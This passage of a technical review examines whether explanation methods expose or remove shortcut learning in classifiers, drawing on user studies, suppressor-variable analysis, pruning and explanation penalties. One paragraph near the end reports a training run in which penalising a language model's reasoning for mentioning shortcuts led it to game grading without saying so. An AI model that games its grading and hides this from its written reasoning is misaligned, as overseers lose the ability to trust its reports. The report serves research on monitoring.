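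When a test image contained the shortcut, influence functions ranked more training images with the shortcut near the top for faulty networks than for clean ones. However, people often judge such rankings by how many of the top images share the test image's class. The faulty networks scored better than the clean ones on this measure, which could give a user false confidence.

### A signal that people can't see

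Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged both the measures and the conclusion. They made two sets of artificial heatmaps for networks that classify simple shapes. The ideal set highlighted only a planted stripe for the faulty network and only the shape for the clean one. The other set was pure noise. The cause-for-concern measure barely separated the two, giving 0.991 for the ideal heatmaps and 0.996 for the noise.

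Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier trained to predict whether an explanation came from a faulty or a clean network. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% is no better than chance. The classifier reached 82% on the ideal heatmaps and 51% on the noise.

The test of real explanation methods used 100 faulty and 100 clean networks for each of three shortcuts: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The classifier learned from explanations of 70 faulty and 70 clean networks and was tested on the remaining 60. The images were computer-drawn shapes, some flat and some three-dimensional. The accuracies below are for the square, the stripe and the noise, in that order.

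| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps from integrated gradients | 79.9 / 83.1 / 71.7% | 100 / 99.6 / 98.7% |
| Influential training examples | 88.7 / 88.1 / 79.5% | 67.5 / 86.7 / 70.3% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5 / 70.7 / 74.4% | 59.5 / 72.0 / 56.9% |

All of these are better than guessing. With the three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps were enough to identify the faulty network more than 98% of the time, even when the image lacked the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class, although a person looking at those heatmaps would see nothing obviously wrong.

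So explanations can contain information about a shortcut even when the image doesn't contain it, which corrects the 2022 findings. This offers the engineer little help, because the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers already knew to be faulty or clean, and the faulty ones all had the same planted shortcut. To repeat this for knee X-rays, she would first have to suspect the tag. Cardozo and colleagues also cannot clearly explain why the concept explanations differ on unrelated images, so the classifier may be detecting a side effect of training on altered pictures.

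### Planted words

Shortcuts in text may be easier to notice, since an explanation can highlight a word that anyone can read. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up words in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In another, the word counted only if a second special word was present, and in a third, the order of two words determined the label. When only the planted words determined the label, the trained networks classified almost 100% of examples correctly, while networks that had never seen the shortcut got 50%. This confirmed that the trained networks were using the planted words.

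The researchers then ranked the words in each text by attribution and measured *precision*, the share of top-ranked words that were planted. For BERT, ranking by gradient size gave a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests and 0.87 in the worst. For an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, the same method scored only about 0.5 on the two-word shortcuts because it tended to rank one planted word at the top and the other far down. On BERT, the precision of integrated gradients ranged from 0.10 to 0.99, depending on the data, the shortcut and settings such as the baseline.

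Some explanations can therefore find a shortcut reliably, but success with one network or one kind of shortcut doesn't carry over to another. Bastings and colleagues recommend planting a shortcut of the suspected type and choosing whichever method finds it. This advice is sensible for a developer who already suspects a type of shortcut, but much less useful for one who doesn't. Every text in their test contained the planted words, as in the known-signal measure. No people took part, and the researchers doubt that a reader could work out even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts.

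### What 200 people decided

Adebayo and colleagues did test people in 2022. Their 200 participants included 51 machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no familiarity with the subject. Each participant judged dog-breed networks and rated how likely they were to recommend them for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups and told only one of them about possible shortcuts. Some participants saw only the network's predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The median ratings were:

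| Explanation | Clean, not told | Clean, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. Concept explanations may have helped informed participants most because they can show a score for a suspected shortcut by name. Knowing about shortcuts did not help on its own, as informed participants who saw only predictions gave the faulty network a 4 and the clean one a 3.

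Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for uninformed users, which seems a little too harsh. Each kind of explanation lowered these users' median rating of the faulty network from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the group without explanations. An engineer who becomes undecided might look more closely before approving a network. The drop means little for the influential images, because the clean network's median also fell to 3. But the clean network stayed at 4 with heatmaps or TCAV, so these explanations did help uninformed users tell the two networks apart, though only by one point.

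Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) found somewhat more suspicion in an earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. In the faulty network's training images, each breed had its own background, such as snow for Great Pyrenees and blue sky for chihuahuas. With gradient and SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median rating was 2 for the faulty network and 4 for the clean one. With integrated gradients, both medians were 3, and the faulty network's average was slightly higher, at 3.05 against 2.81.

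The 2020 task was easier in one important way, because all the test photographs contained the telltale backgrounds and participants could have noticed the snow without the heatmaps. No group judged the networks without heatmaps, so the study can't separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the photographs.

Participants rejected a network trained on random labels much more firmly, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1 with the three methods. Their main reason was its visibly wrong predictions rather than the heatmaps. People rarely have this clue when a network uses a shortcut, because its predictions are usually right when the shortcut is present. For the background shortcut, most participants said that the heatmap didn't highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the network. The researchers caution that people may rely less on the predictions in a task where they can't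 judge them.

### When explanations raise trust

Recent user studies often don't measure whether people detect an unknown shortcut. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants first read about the classic case of wolves and snow, then marked concepts that seemed irrelevant, so they resembled the informed group above. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a heatmap gave them enough information and whether it made them trust the classification. A high rating doesn't mean that the heatmap would expose a shortcut.

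Trust can even rise when the explanation leaves out the shortcut. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. Its accuracy was 93.7%, slightly below the 94.8% it would have had if it predicted that everyone passes. One group saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's decisions and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of each candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All this information was correct, but none of it identified the two features the model used.

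People who saw all the information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. They also reported more trust than those who saw the least information. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other two groups. Nobody worked out the whole rule, and only three people got part of it.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out scores for how much each feature mattered, so their result doesn't show that accurate scores would have failed. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) suggests that they might have helped. Charts that stated the size and direction of each feature's effect improved people's understanding of biased models by 0.68 standard deviations, raised perceived bias by 0.22 and lowered trust by 0.26. But such charts need named features, such as race or income,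 and the pixels of an X-ray don't have names.

An uninformative explanation can be worse than none. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), such explanations made people less able to predict a classifier's decisions.

The largest of the recent studies looked at what happens when the model is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with and without an AI's prediction. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's university department. Each person judged 12 photographs, of which the AI got 10 right and 2 wrong. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, once they saw the AI's answer:

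| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Heatmaps did not protect people from the AI's mistakes, and those mistakes did significantly more damage when people saw written explanations than when they saw only the prediction. If these effects stayed the same at other accuracy levels, written explanations would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time. A classifier's accuracy can easily fall below that in a group where its shortcut points to the wrong answer.

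This study did not test shortcuts, and its written explanations could not have revealed one, because the language model described features of the photograph that fitted the classifier's prediction, regardless of what the classifier had used. For example, when the classifier mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's uneven shape.

The 153 primary care doctors in the study had a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph. Wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, but without the AI their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. Medical students followed the AI more than doctors did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise protects people.

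In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, says that the people who could benefit most are often the most likely to be misled. The researchers classed participants as deferential if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. Among untrained participants, the deferential group was right 65.8% of the time without help, compared with 72.5% for the rest. But less skilled people would meet that definition more often even if they ignored the AI, so the comparison probably overstates the link between low skill and deference.

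The timing of the AI's suggestion also mattered. When doctors saw it before making their own diagnosis, the share who deferred to it rose by 19 points with written explanations. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

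## When does a sensible-looking explanation hide a shortcut?

Eye doctors look for signs of glaucoma at the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the back of the eye. A heatmap centred on the disc therefore looks reassuring, even if the classifier is using the wrong property of the disc. Doctors compare the disc with the cup, the hollow at its centre, because an unusually large cup can be a sign of the disease. A classifier could instead be using the size of the disc alone, which isn't a sign of glaucoma.

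### The right place, the wrong property

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, trained glaucoma classifiers on a collection of 1,345 eye photographs. They covered part of each picture in different ways and trained separate networks for each way:

| Visible part of the photograph | AUC |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
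| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

These scores show no sign of a shortcut, since the networks were close to guessing once the disc was removed. The researchers also used SHAP, a method that divides a picture into patches and covers different combinations of them to estimate how much each patch contributes to the prediction. SHAP highlighted the disc, but also the edges of the picture, which differed between the three cameras used for the collection.

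The researchers then enlarged the masks for one class only. For the networks trained on the disc alone, the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0, a perfect separation of the classes caused by a change unrelated to disease. These networks had learned from discs cut out against a black background, where size is unusually easy to judge, so a network trained on whole photographs may depend on size less. But its heatmap would look much the same however much it depended on size. A counterfactual would be more useful here if a generator could change the disc's size without changing its proportions.

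The same study found much clearer evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. Networks trained and tested on X-rays with the lungs covered by a black rectangle still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray. For all five conditions in the study, networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

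Some of this may be legitimate, because an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can remain visible outside the mask. But a radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs masked found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease, one of them an enlarged heart. Covering the relevant region therefore revealed a likely problem in the X-rays but not the one in the eye photographs, because the suspicious property there belongs to the relevant region itself.

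### Signals that nobody can see

Heatmaps are poorly suited to signals that cover the whole image, such as the pink tint in skin photographs or the blurred background in the experiments on unsuspecting users. People can see a tint or a blur once someone points it out, but Sourget and colleagues warn that an explanation of a single image may miss the faint noise that a particular scanner leaves in every image.

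A *vision encoder* is a network that turns a picture into a representation. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that these representations depend partly on the camera model and on how software compressed the file. Two photographs can therefore have more similar representations because they came from the same kind of camera.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Invisible Shortcuts* that encoders pick up irrelevant traces of the camera because cameras and subjects are correlated in the training data. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken with longer lenses than photographs of plots of land, so a network that can detect traces of the lens has a small clue to the subject.

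In one experiment, researchers gave each class in ImageNet its own setting for JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking photo files. They varied how often an image got its class's setting instead of a random one, then trained a network on each version. As the correlation between class and setting grew stronger, the network's representations revealed the setting more clearly. Accuracy rose on test images with the same artificial correlation, but fell on the original test images when the correlation was strong. An ordinary test set, which shares the training data's correlations, would therefore have ranked the worst network highest.

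The researchers also measured how much the compression setting interfered with recognition. They classified each test image by finding the most similar labelled images. In one version, the labelled images of the correct class shared the test image's compression setting. In the other, the labelled images of the wrong classes shared it. The accuracy gap between the two versions grew with the correlation in the training data.

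The same happened with real camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs from a web collection, with weaker, natural and stronger correlations between camera settings and subject. Camera settings interfered most with the network trained on the strongest correlations.

These experiments changed the compression or the camera and measured the effect, without using heatmaps. That works only if someone has thought of either as a possible problem. An explanation can sometimes help find problems nobody has thought of if it assigns credit to something other than parts of the image. Kauffmann and colleagues did this for the factory-inspection model whose heatmaps mostly marked real defects. They inserted a step that converts the picture into coarse and fine wave patterns and then back into pixels. The step leaves the prediction unchanged but lets layer-wise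 relevance propagation credit the patterns as well as the pixels, which is how they found that the model depended on very fine detail.

Camera traces are easier to remove than to see. Stojnić and colleagues randomly blurred training images, shifted their colours and turned some grey, which made a network much less sensitive to compression and to which camera took the picture. Its accuracy on sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%, though part of that gain may come from training on grey images, which probably helps with sketches regardless of camera traces.

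They also repaired already trained encoders by adding one layer, trained to keep the representation similar while making the compression setting hard to predict. This reduced sensitivity to the camera as well, although the training had used only compression. It often improved accuracy on unusual images, but it sometimes hurt encoders that had not been very sensitive. Removing the traces is also a drawback for detecting AI-generated pictures, because the encoders most sensitive to the traces were noticeably better at that task.

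### When a harmless feature lights up

The opposite mistake is to see a suspicious feature in an explanation and wrongly conclude that it is a shortcut. Suppose an X-ray classifier measures two things, the brightness of the lungs and the brightness of an empty corner of the film. Let $z$ be 1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, and let $\eta$ be the extra brightness that the machine's settings add to the whole film. The settings have nothing to do with the diagnosis. The two measurements are

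$$x_{\text{lungs}} = z + \eta, \qquad x_{\text{corner}} = \eta .$$

A sick patient on a normal film ($\eta = 0$) has a lung brightness of 1. So does a healthy patient on a bright film ($\eta = 2$). The lungs alone can't separate these patients, but subtracting the corner can:

$$f = x_{\text{lungs}} - x_{\text{corner}} = z .$$

The score is now 1 for the sick patient and −1 for the healthy one. The corner is a *suppressor variable*. It carries no information about the diagnosis by itself, but it helps by letting the model cancel the noise in another feature.

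For the healthy patient, multiplying each gradient by its feature's value gives 1 for the lungs and −2 for the corner, so the corner seems to matter more. Deleting the corner by setting its brightness to 0 raises the score to 1 and changes the diagnosis to "sick". A developer who followed the advice to check a heatmap by editing the image would now feel sure they had found a shortcut.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes many explanation methods on a more general version of this example. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, the usual forms of SHAP, and tests that delete or shuffle a feature and measure the loss of accuracy all assign importance to the suppressor. Counterfactuals change it. In some versions of the problem, the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature.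 *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) also lists layer-wise relevance propagation among the affected methods.

A few methods assign the suppressor exactly zero importance because they also use the statistics of the data. One of them, Pattern, computes the covariance of each feature with the model's score. If half the patients are sick, the covariance is 1 for the lungs and 0 for the corner. Pattern-CAVs, the concept directions described earlier, use the same idea.

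I would not call zero the correct answer, though.

The model does use the corner, and it would fail if a hospital started cropping its films. Attribution to a suppressor such as the corner correctly describes the model, and is wrong only if the reader takes it to mean that the corner predicts disease.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a reader could easily misread an attribution, using the example of a blood sugar test for diabetes in patients who have eaten breakfast. Each gram of carbohydrate raises the reading by 0.4 and diabetes raises it by 40, from a base of 85. A reading of 129 is therefore expected from a healthy person who ate 110 grams or a diabetic who ate 10. At that reading, a bigger breakfast makes a diagnosis of diabetes less likely because it explains the high blood sugar. An ordinary attribution therefore counts a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes,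 and a careless reader might conclude that eating more carbohydrate protects against the disease.

Checking each feature separately against the diagnosis would avoid this error, but it would miss features that matter only in combination, as in the XOR rule. Martin and Haufe instead calculate how informative each feature would be if someone had set the other features by intervention rather than observed them, which assigns no importance to breakfast. The calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which is feasible for breakfast and blood sugar but hard to imagine for the pixels of an X-ray.

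Suppressors may not even be the main reason that harmless features light up. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a potential shortcut. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it could only be a nuisance or a suppressor. In the last, it never appeared in training. The table gives the AUC on each kind of test set:

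| Watermark in training | Mostly on dogs | On half of each | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks in the first row had learned the shortcut, and their AUC fell sharply when the watermark stopped being informative. Yet the heatmaps looked much the same in all three conditions. When a test image had a watermark, the watermarked area typically got about twice the average attribution, whichever network was being explained. The watermark's presence accounted for 45 to 67% of the variation in attribution, depending on the method, while whether the network had trained on informative or uninformative watermarks accounted for only 2 to 3%.

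Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods mostly respond to whatever stands out in the picture. They support this with an experiment in which they reversed the brightness scale, so that bright pixels had low values. The pictures contained the same information and the networks were about as accurate, but with three of the five methods the watermark now lowered the attribution in its area. For one of the three, integrated gradients, this happened only in networks trained on data that included watermarks.

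The conclusion goes a little too far. The researchers ignored whether each attribution counted for or against a class, and a watermark that consistently counts towards "dog" would be more suspicious than one that doesn't. The networks trained without watermarks also did worse when one appeared, so their heatmaps may have correctly shown that it affected the output. The study also used one type of network, with the methods' default settings. But a bright watermark on a heatmap is still clearly weak evidence that the network learned a shortcut. The evidence about the copyright tag in the horse photographs is stronger because pasting the tag onto a car changed the prediction.

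Acting on such a heatmap could do harm. The networks in the middle row were equally accurate with and without watermarks, so they needed no repair. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a network that uses a watermark only to cancel noise could lower its accuracy without any benefit.

They found the same pattern with a signal that covers the whole image. They darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles in a set of photographs, and gave the network lightness as a separate channel so it could receive its own attribution. The network learned the shortcut, and its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer depended on the class. But four of the five methods attributed more to lightness in brighter pictures, whether or not the network had learned to use it.

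### When the shortcut is missing from the images

A hospital that buys a classifier may have none of the images used to train it. If none of the hospital's own X-rays carries the tag, every heatmap can be accurate without revealing the shortcut. Clark and colleagues mention that people can also manipulate explanations, so a clean heatmap from a seller is even weaker evidence.

*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) proposed a way to repair a shortcut that nobody has seen. The user collects images that the network classifies correctly and whose explanations look right. The method, *Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization* (EGEM), then weakens any parts of the network not used to classify those images. Kauffmann and colleagues also removed parts of a network when they repaired CLIP, but they already knew that the problem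 was text.

EGEM tries to keep the approved explanations unchanged while making the network less sensitive overall. Take a connection whose original weight is $w_{\text{old}}$, coming from a neuron with activation $a$. In simplified form, the method chooses the new weight $w$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,(w - w_{\text{old}})^2 + \lambda w^2 .$$

The first term is the change in the explanations, averaged over the approved images. The second penalises any remaining sensitivity, and the user sets $\lambda$ to decide how much this matters. Setting the derivative to zero gives

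$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2] + \lambda}\, w_{\text{old}} .$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, a neuron that responds to lung disease and has an average squared activation of 4 keeps 80% of its weight. A neuron that responds only to the tag never activates on the approved images, so its weight falls to 0. This removes the shortcut without anyone having to identify it.

Explanations play a smaller part in this method than its name suggests. The final formula contains only activations, so explanations matter mainly for choosing the images. In most of the experiments, the researchers didn't inspect any explanations. They removed the images with the known shortcut and treated every remaining correctly classified image as approved.

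The basic version would still keep a neuron that responds to both lungs and tags, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, works on combinations of neurons that tend to vary together in the approved images. On handwritten digits, the basic version removed the classifier's reliance on a small mark in the corner, but it lost accuracy when the shortcut was a blur, a colour shift or a missing part of the digit. PCA-EGEM handled all of these.

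To measure the benefit, the researchers added the shortcut to test examples of every class. For film reviews, the shortcut was the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion", which they had added to a quarter of the positive training reviews. The original network correctly classified 92.4% of ordinary reviews but only 50% of reviews with the sentence. PCA-EGEM lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews to 90.1% but raised it to 88.8% on reviews with the sentence.

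Results on images were more mixed. On skin photographs where coloured patches were associated with harmless moles, PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on patched images by more than 10 points and kept its accuracy on clean ones, but didn't completely remove the dependence on patches. Retraining the network on the clean images hardly helped with the patches, which suggests that a trained network can keep relying on a shortcut even when the new training images don't contain it. For mountain bikes, where the shortcut was a grey frame around the picture, no method improved on the original network. The shortcut had only a small effect, and the repair may have done more harm than good.

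PCA-EGEM can also remove useful features. In photographs of faces, it made a network better at recognizing blond men and blond people wearing neckties, whom the network had often missed. But the network got worse on people in hats and on blurry pictures, where the hair is hard to see and it had probably relied on weaker clues. The risk is greater with few approved images, because they may not include every feature the network should use.

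The user can't measure whether the repair has worked, since that would require images with the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues suggest pruning as strongly as possible while losing no more than 1 to 5% of accuracy on the clean images. This is a rule of thumb, and the best setting varied between their datasets.

EGEM also depends on the approved images being free of the shortcut. It would probably do little to stop a classifier from relying on the size of the optic disc or the traces left by a camera, because every eye photograph shows a disc and comes from some camera. The neurons that respond to these features would be active on the approved images, so EGEM would keep them.

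## Does penalising a model's explanations during training remove the shortcut?

EGEM is for shortcuts that nobody has found. A developer who already knows about the tag can target it directly by marking the corner of the X-ray where it appears and retraining the network with a penalty on any explanation that highlights that corner. The tag stays in the images, but the penalty is meant to make the network rely on the lungs instead.

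### Right for the Right Reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the best-known version of this penalty. A person or a program supplies a mask $A$ for each training example, with a 1 for every pixel that should not matter and a 0 for the rest. Training then minimises

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

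The "right answers" term is the usual loss, where $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class. The "right reasons" term adds up the squared gradient at each pixel $d$ inside the mask. The last term, weight decay, keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small and is also common in ordinary training.

The formula penalises large gradients on the tag but doesn't encourage large ones on the lungs. Ross and colleagues left out a term for this because nobody knows in advance how large the lung gradients should be, and because they should be small anyway when the network is confident.

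One experiment tested the penalty on handwritten digits. Each training image had a small grey square in a randomly chosen corner, and the square's brightness revealed the digit. The brightness was 255 − 25 × the digit, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a dark one. In the test images, the brightness was random.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits without squares | 98% | 96% |
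| Digits with squares, no penalty | 99.6% | 55% |
| Digits with squares, penalty on the squares | not given | about 96% |

This is good evidence because the test measured the network's answers when the squares were misleading, rather than relying on another heatmap. In a second experiment, the researchers attached irrelevant flower measurements to tumour data so that either set of features could identify the class. An unpenalised network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% without the flower measurements, while a penalised network did almost equally well with and without them.

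The user must choose the penalty's strength, $\lambda_1$, but can't rely on accuracy on validation images that contain the same tags. Ross and colleagues suggest raising $\lambda_1$ until the two labelled terms in the loss are about the same size. In their test, a value off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far stronger penalty kept the network from learning from the labels, and it did no better than guessing.

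Masks also take work to make. In a test on tiny artificial images, either of two rules could classify the images, and the network always learned the one about the corners. A penalty on the masked corners made it learn the other rule, but this took about 1,000 masked examples, or 5% of the data. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of them. With a weaker penalty or fewer masks, the network often mixed the two rules, so a penalty can reduce reliance on a shortcut without removing it.

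Ross and colleagues also tried the method without a person marking which pixels to ignore. Their program trains a network, masks the pixels with the largest gradients, trains another network that has to avoid them, and repeats. On the digits, one repetition recovered the normal accuracy, though some later networks relied on the squares again. An expert still has to examine the resulting networks and decide which one uses the right features.

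### Penalising a contribution instead of a gradient

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the gradient with a method called contextual decomposition. The user picks a group of pixels, such as those of the tag, and the method splits the network's score, layer by layer, into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. In the two-feature X-ray model, where the score is 3 × tag + 1 × lesion, an X-ray with both features has $\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 1$. The penalty is

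$$\lambda \sum \lvert \beta - \text{target} \rvert ,$$

with a target of 0 for a feature that should not count.

Penalising contextual decomposition scores takes less computation than penalising gradients, which requires the gradient of a gradient and more than doubles the memory needed. It can also penalise combinations of pixels, which matters when the shortcut shares its pixels with the intended feature. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. No mask can separate a digit's colour from its shape, so they penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. The gradient penalty left it at 0.2%, although it had done slightly better than contextual decomposition on the grey squares (99.0% against 97.2%). At 31%, the network still misread most digits, so it still depended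 heavily on colour.

Their most realistic test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancers did. A program found the patches by their colour, so nobody had to draw masks. The table shows the AUC, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Test images without patches | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
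| Ordinary, leaving out training images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The new penalty scored highest, but only 0.01 above simply discarding the photographs with patches. The gradient penalty seriously hurt performance, although the comparison may be unfair. Because of memory limits, Rieger and colleagues had to train it on small batches with a very low learning rate, and they could not try many other settings.

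These scores also can't show whether the network still depends on the patches, because neither test set contains a cancer with a patch. The danger is that the network would classify such a cancer as harmless because of the patch. Rieger and colleagues show heatmaps in which the patches matter less after training. The heatmaps come from a different explanation method than the one in the penalty, which makes them slightly stronger evidence, but pasting patches onto the cancer images and testing the network on them would have been a much better check.

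The penalty can also make a network rely more on a feature. Rieger and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. An ordinary network wrongly flagged 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the network hardly changed these rates, giving 44% and 23%, because other features such as age differ between the groups. Using the penalty to give race more importance lowered the rates to 39% and 20% without reducing accuracy. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because there were only five runs, with a spread of up to 4 points. The result still suggests that an explanation with no sign of race is a bad target if the aim is to treat the groups equally.

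### A flat gradient can hide a cliff

Both kinds of penalty act on an explanation, so they reduce the classifier's dependence on the shortcut only as far as the explanation measures it. Rieger and colleagues explicitly assume that the explanation method is truthful. This assumption fails for gradients when a score levels off, as the capped X-ray score did, and a penalty can then do harm.

Let $x$ be 1 if an X-ray has a tag and 0 if it doesn't, and let the network's probability of "sick" be

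$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - 0.5)}} .$$

The number $k$ sets how steep the curve is. The gradient is $k\,p(1-p)$, and it is the same at both ends:

| Steepness $k$ | Probability without tag | Probability with tag | Gradient at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.818 | 0.447 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.066 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 |

At $k = 10$, the prediction depends entirely on the tag, yet the gradient is only about 0.07 because the output changes at intermediate values of $x$, which no X-ray has. A penalty on the squared gradient would be 0.004. Lowering $k$ to 3 would make the network less dependent on the tag but raise the penalty to 0.2, while making the curve steeper would remove almost all of the penalty. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so a penalty applied from $k = 10$ pushes the network to depend more on the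 tag, even as the heatmap gets cleaner.

The formula from 2017 escapes this particular trap. It uses the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, which here is $k(1 - 2p)$. At $k = 10$ that is about 9.9 in size at both ends, and it grows as the curve gets steeper. But two hidden neurons are enough to get around this version as well. Let the network compute the score

$$s(x) = -5 + 10\,\big[\max(0,\, 5x - 2) - \max(0,\, 5x - 3)\big]$$

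and turn it into a probability in the usual way. The score is −5 whenever $x$ is below 0.4 and 5 whenever it is above 0.6. The probability again goes from 0.007 to 0.993, and now every gradient at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ is exactly zero, with or without logarithms.

Ross and colleagues listed as a limitation that gradients can be zero far from the point where the decision changes. A network can therefore satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut, though their results on the grey squares show that training doesn't always lead to this. If a penalised network's gradient heatmap shows nothing on the tag, the network may have stopped using the tag, or its prediction may still change sharply at tag values where nobody measured the gradient. Only changing the tag and watching the prediction can distinguish the two. Contextual decomposition should be less vulnerable to this problem because it scores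 a contribution rather than a slope, but its split between $\beta$ and $\gamma$ is only one way of dividing up the score.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar problem in a Google training run that accidentally penalised a language model's written reasoning when it mentioned taking a shortcut. "Shortcut" here means a way round the task, such as gaming the grading, rather than a spurious feature. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's safety report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that solutions showed 26% more signs of such behaviour by the end of training. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty probably suppressed them. Written reasoning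 isn't an attribution, but in both cases the model could reduce the loss by changing its explanation without changing its behaviour.

### Constraining the neighbourhood

If a gradient can be flat at every training image and steep in between, an obvious reply is to penalise it in between as well. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, do this with a method called R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". For each image $x$ with mask $m$, the penalty is

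$$\max_{\lVert \xi \rVert \le \epsilon} \big\lVert\, m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \,\big\rVert .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, so $\xi$ changes only the masked pixels, by at most $\epsilon$ in total. The penalty is the largest gradient on the masked pixels that any such change can produce.

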